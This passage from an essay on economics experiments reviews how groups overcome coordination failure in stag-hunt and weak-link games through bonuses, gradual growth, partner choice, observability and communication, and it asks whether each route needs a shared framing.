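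But the investment is wasted if the partner then picks the individual task, so the partners need some trust before they can build more. The partners invested less than would have been best for the pair. When each investment added more to the value of the team task, they invested more and got the best joint result more often. Gill and colleagues also found signs that people read an investment as a promise to choose the team task. This promise is more credible than cheap talk because it costs something.

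The players' traits also mattered. Pairs got the best possible result in 43 percent of their matches. The rate was about five percentage points higher for pairs who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reading other people's mental states, and about seven points higher for pairs who were one standard deviation more inclined to choose stag in earlier games. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, similarly found that people who choose stag are more likely to cooperate in games with no fixed end. An organisation could therefore reach the efficient equilibrium partly by hiring people inclined toward it.

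### Bonuses

The turnaround game, in which leaders' messages worked so well, was first used to test incentives. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) had firms of four employees play for 30 rounds with no manager who could speak. The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds, and the lowest effort was zero in 71 percent of the results. The bonus then rose to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms and stayed at 6 in the rest.

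Raising the bonus to 14 improved coordination no more than raising it to 8, although the break-even probability is 63 percent at a bonus of 8 and only 36 percent at 14. This suggests that the bonus did not work only by lowering the break-even probability. Nearly all employees put in more effort after a rise of any size, and where enough of them made a large jump, the others usually followed. When the experimenters later cut the bonus from 14 to 10 or even 6, effort mostly held up. Raising the bonus ten rounds later had a weaker effect.

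Brandts and Cooper concluded that the bonus increase mattered mainly as a "coordinating device". Everyone could see that everyone else had just been given a reason to try again. Coordination did not improve in firms where the experimenters merely paused play and announced that the bonus was still 6.

Their companion study, *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004), contains two results that are hard to explain by money alone. Some firms started with a bonus of 10, which fell to 6 after 20 rounds. Where employees could see only the lowest effort in the firm, the cut led many of them to work harder at first, as if they took the announcement as a chance to try again. Where employees could see everybody's effort, the same bonus of 10 produced better coordination when it replaced a bonus of 6 than when it had been in place from the start.

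This is close to a framing effect, since the same pay has a different effect depending on what people compare it with. But it does not require anyone to describe the work differently, and a focal point explains it equally well. Unlike a constant bonus, a rise in the bonus marks a moment when everyone might move together.

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*, are less encouraging about temporary incentives. They let groups settle on the lowest effort, then temporarily offered flat rewards for better coordination or imposed flat penalties for poor coordination, some worth real money and others nominal. All kinds improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to slip back afterward.

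The results with nominal incentives support the idea that an incentive is partly a signal. The relapse is harder to explain this way, because a group that has reached the efficient equilibrium has no reason to leave it when the signal stops. Perhaps players took the end of the incentive as a signal that the others might now give up. Hamman and colleagues used flat sums, whereas Brandts and Cooper's bonus grew with every hour of shared effort. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and it is not clear which difference explains why only one kind of improvement lasted.

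The best-known field example is Continental Airlines in the mid-1990s, which Marc Knez and Duncan Simester studied and Brandts and Cooper summarise. A late departure delays other flights by holding up gates, crews and connecting passengers, so one quick ground crew can do little if the others are slow. Continental introduced a company-wide bonus for on-time arrival. Knez and Simester attribute much of the bonus's success to its company-wide scope, because employees could assume that colleagues elsewhere were also trying harder.

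One employee's effort hardly changes an airline's overall on-time record, so the money alone gave each employee only a weak reason to work harder. That makes the explanation based on expectations plausible. But this is one company, at a time when its managers were trying everything they could to rescue it, and the case has some of the same weaknesses as the story of Iacocca at Chrysler.

### Growing the group and choosing partners

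Large groups usually fail at the weak-link game. In an experiment published in 2006, Roberto Weber tried to avoid this by starting with a small group and adding members one or a few at a time. The newcomers knew how the group had done so far.

Effort is easier to justify when a group grows one person at a time. With the original weak-link payoffs, effort is worthwhile if there is a 50 percent chance that everyone else will match it. In a group of twelve strangers, each member must therefore be about 94 percent sure of each of the others. But if one person joins eleven who already trust each other completely, the eleven need only be 50 percent sure of her, and she can see that they have always worked hard.

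Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, summarise Weber's results. Groups that grew to up to nine members reliably stayed above the lowest effort, though they rarely reached the highest. With twelve members, about a third of the groups occasionally reached the highest level, which is much better than groups that start at that size. But slow growth is far from a complete solution, and it only works for an organisation that is young or patient enough to grow that way.

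Riedl and colleagues let group members choose whom they interacted with. At Maastricht University, groups of 8 or 24 people played 30 rounds with the original weak-link payoffs, each choosing an effort from 1 to 7. In half of the conditions, everyone had to interact with everyone else. In the other half, each member proposed partners, and two people interacted only if each had proposed the other. A member's payoff then depended on the lowest effort among her own partners and was proportionally smaller if she had fewer partners.

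Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. If all of them interact, the seven get 10 points each and the eighth gets 70. If the seven exclude her, they each get six-sevenths of 130, about 111 points, and she gets nothing.

| Group size | Partners | Average lowest effort (1 to 7) | Group earnings per round | Best possible earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fixed | 2.9 | 630 | 1,040 |
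| 8 | Chosen | 6.3 | 913 | 1,040 |
| 24 | Fixed | 1.0 | 1,493 | 3,120 |
| 24 | Chosen | 5.4 | 2,444 | 3,120 |

The groups of eight started out much alike, with an average effort of 5.7 when partners were fixed and 6.0 when they weren't. The difference came from how people treated low contributors. When someone had put in less effort than a partner and the least of all that partner's contacts, the partner dropped her in the next round 39 percent of the time. People almost never dropped a partner who had worked at least as hard as they had. Between 72 and 81 percent of the low contributors who were dropped then raised their effort, and the others took them back. By about the tenth round, nearly everyone was interacting with everyone at the highest effort, so the successful groups were just as large as the ones that had failed.

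The players had no leader and could not talk. Standard theory did not predict the result either. Riedl and colleagues used a common method for finding the equilibrium a population reaches in the long run, and it predicted the lowest effort in both versions of the game. If anything, choosing partners should make coordination harder, because it adds a huge number of equilibria in which the group splits into cliques.

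The experiment gave partner choice favourable conditions. Everyone could look up every other member's choices in all earlier rounds, and dropping someone took one click. By contrast, Riedl and colleagues point out that a person who wants to get away from one neighbour may have to move, and lose the good neighbours too. Dropping someone is also a punishment, and in about half of the cases it lowered the payoff of the person who did it. Partner choice therefore changes payoffs as well as membership, and an employer who can't let staff refuse to work with each other can't use it. Each condition had only three groups of 24, but the results were so far apart that this hardly matters.

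Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle reached a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, hunters learn from experience both whom to hunt with and what to hunt. If they change partners easily but habits slowly, stag hunters find one another and do well, and the others eventually copy them. If habits change faster than partnerships, hare hunting usually spreads first.

With the Montpellier payoffs and random meetings, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only if they make up more than 80 percent of the population. If half of all meetings are between hunters of the same kind and the rest are random, the threshold falls to 27 percent. If 60 percent of meetings are between hunters of the same kind, stag hunters do at least as well as hare hunters however few they are.

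### Seeing and talking

Information about what others do can also help a group recover. Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus from 6 to 10 after ten rounds in 19 firms. After each round, employees saw all four efforts in nine firms and only the lowest in the other ten. Effort jumped in both groups right after the increase, then kept rising in the firms where employees saw all four efforts and fell in the others.

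The difference between the conditions came from employees who had worked more than the firm's lowest effort. They tended to cut back in the next round in both conditions, but by 75 percent more when they saw only the minimum. Someone who has worked 40 hours and sees a minimum of zero can't tell whether one colleague is holding out or all three are, and she might be willing to wait if it were only one. Brandts and Cooper therefore advise managers to publicise even failed attempts to do better, so that the people who made them know they weren't alone.

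The advice works only if there are attempts to publicise. The followers in Nottingham also saw all four efforts, and each effort of zero they saw made them more likely to give up.

People can also tell each other what they intend to do. In Agranov's stag hunt in which both players gained, announcements from both players helped much less than an announcement from one, because two messages could conflict. Both players announced the efficient action in only 62 percent of pairs, and pairs played it only when both had announced it. Avoiding such conflicts is one reason to want a leader, though a randomly chosen player was enough.

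In Agranov's game, everyone knew the payoffs. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), 127 pairs of students had to work out the payoffs as they played an online stag hunt for 40 rounds. Pairs who could talk reached the stag–stag outcome more and more often, while pairs who couldn't talk did not improve.

Talk could reassure each player about what the other will do, and it could also help the pair discover that hunting stag together is the best outcome. A player who tries stag alone a few times gets a poor payoff and may conclude that stag is a bad option. Two players who share their results can find out that stag is bad only when one player hunts it alone. The design doesn't separate these effects. In many real groups, people also have to discover the payoffs, and a conversation may well change which game they think they are playing.

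### The routes side by side

For comparison, the last two rows of the table give the results for one of the labels in Montpellier and for leaders whom a computer picked in the Florida experiment.

| Route | What it changes | Size of effect | Is a shared frame also needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower break-even probability | Payoffs, and through them beliefs | 97% hunt stag at a break-even probability of 24%, and 9% at 91% | No |
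| Investing in the team first | Payoffs, and beliefs through the signal it sends | Best joint result in 43% of matches, and more often when investment adds more | No |
| Higher bonus, no leader | Payoffs and beliefs | Lowest effort rises from 0 to 5 hours out of 40 (bonus from 6 to 10, in Florida) | Probably not, but everyone must see the change |
| Growing from a small core | Membership and information | Effort above the minimum in groups of up to 9, and full efficiency now and then at 12 | No, but newcomers must know the group's history |
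| Choosing partners | Membership and payoffs | Average lowest effort rises from 2.9 to 6.3 out of 7 in groups of 8, and from 1.0 to 5.4 in groups of 24 | No |
| Seeing everyone's effort | Information | Those who try cut back much less (the cut is 75% larger if they see only the minimum) | No |
| Talk between equals | Beliefs, and sometimes the perceived game | Efficient outcome rises from 20% to 51% of pairs | Unclear |
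| Label on an option | Probably beliefs | Both hunt stag in 90% of pairs instead of 65%, possibly by chance | It is the frame |
| Leader who writes freely | Beliefs, perhaps also the frame | Lowest effort rises from 0 to 20 hours out of 40 | Unclear |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the games differed in difficulty. The break-even probability was 50 percent in Maastricht and 83 percent in Florida at a bonus of 6. Only the Florida experiment tested two methods on the same game, and there a leader's messages were far more effective than a higher bonus. Nobody has compared messages with partner choice, which would be the most important comparison because partner choice has produced the largest effect in the largest groups.

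### Does every route need a shared understanding?

A defender of framing can answer that all of these routes work by giving people a shared understanding of their situation. There is some support for this. Brandts and Cooper themselves think that a bonus increase matters as a cue for everyone to move together, and they recommend that managers explain what it is for. Members who drop a slacker may be teaching the group that low effort is unacceptable. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* suggests that talk may work by creating a common group identity. It cites an experiment in which researchers sorted people into arbitrary groups, such as "heads" and "tails", and found that they hunted stag more often when they knew that their partner was in the same group.

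"Shared understanding" can mean two things. It may mean only that each person expects the others to cooperate. In that sense the answer is correct, but it is true of every group at the efficient equilibrium, because without those expectations its members would not stay there. No experiment could therefore disprove it. It also doesn't help a leader, because it describes the state she wants her group to reach but not how to get there.

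Alternatively, it may mean that people come to describe the situation in the same way and cooperate because of it. This claim can be tested, and some evidence contradicts it. The students at Brown responded to sixteen tables of numbers, and it is hard to see what description they could have come to share. In Maastricht, the players may well have come to think of low effort as letting the group down. But nobody proposed that idea to them, and if they did adopt it, they probably got it from watching people lose their partners. In that case, the frame was a result of the successful route rather than its cause.

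The narrower claim is more likely to hold where people have to interpret what has happened. Employees may take a raise as a sign that management is generous, that it is desperate, or that everyone is about to try again, and if they interpret it differently, they may fail to coordinate. An experimenter could test this by giving every firm the same raise and publicly explaining its purpose in only some of them. If the explanation made no difference, the visible raise would be enough on its own. Brandts and Cooper recommend explaining the raise but did not test whether doing so helps.

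How long the improvement lasts would also help settle this. If a raise gives a group a new understanding of its work, the group should keep cooperating after the raise ends. Brandts and Cooper's firms mostly kept cooperating, but Hamman and colleagues' groups mostly did not.
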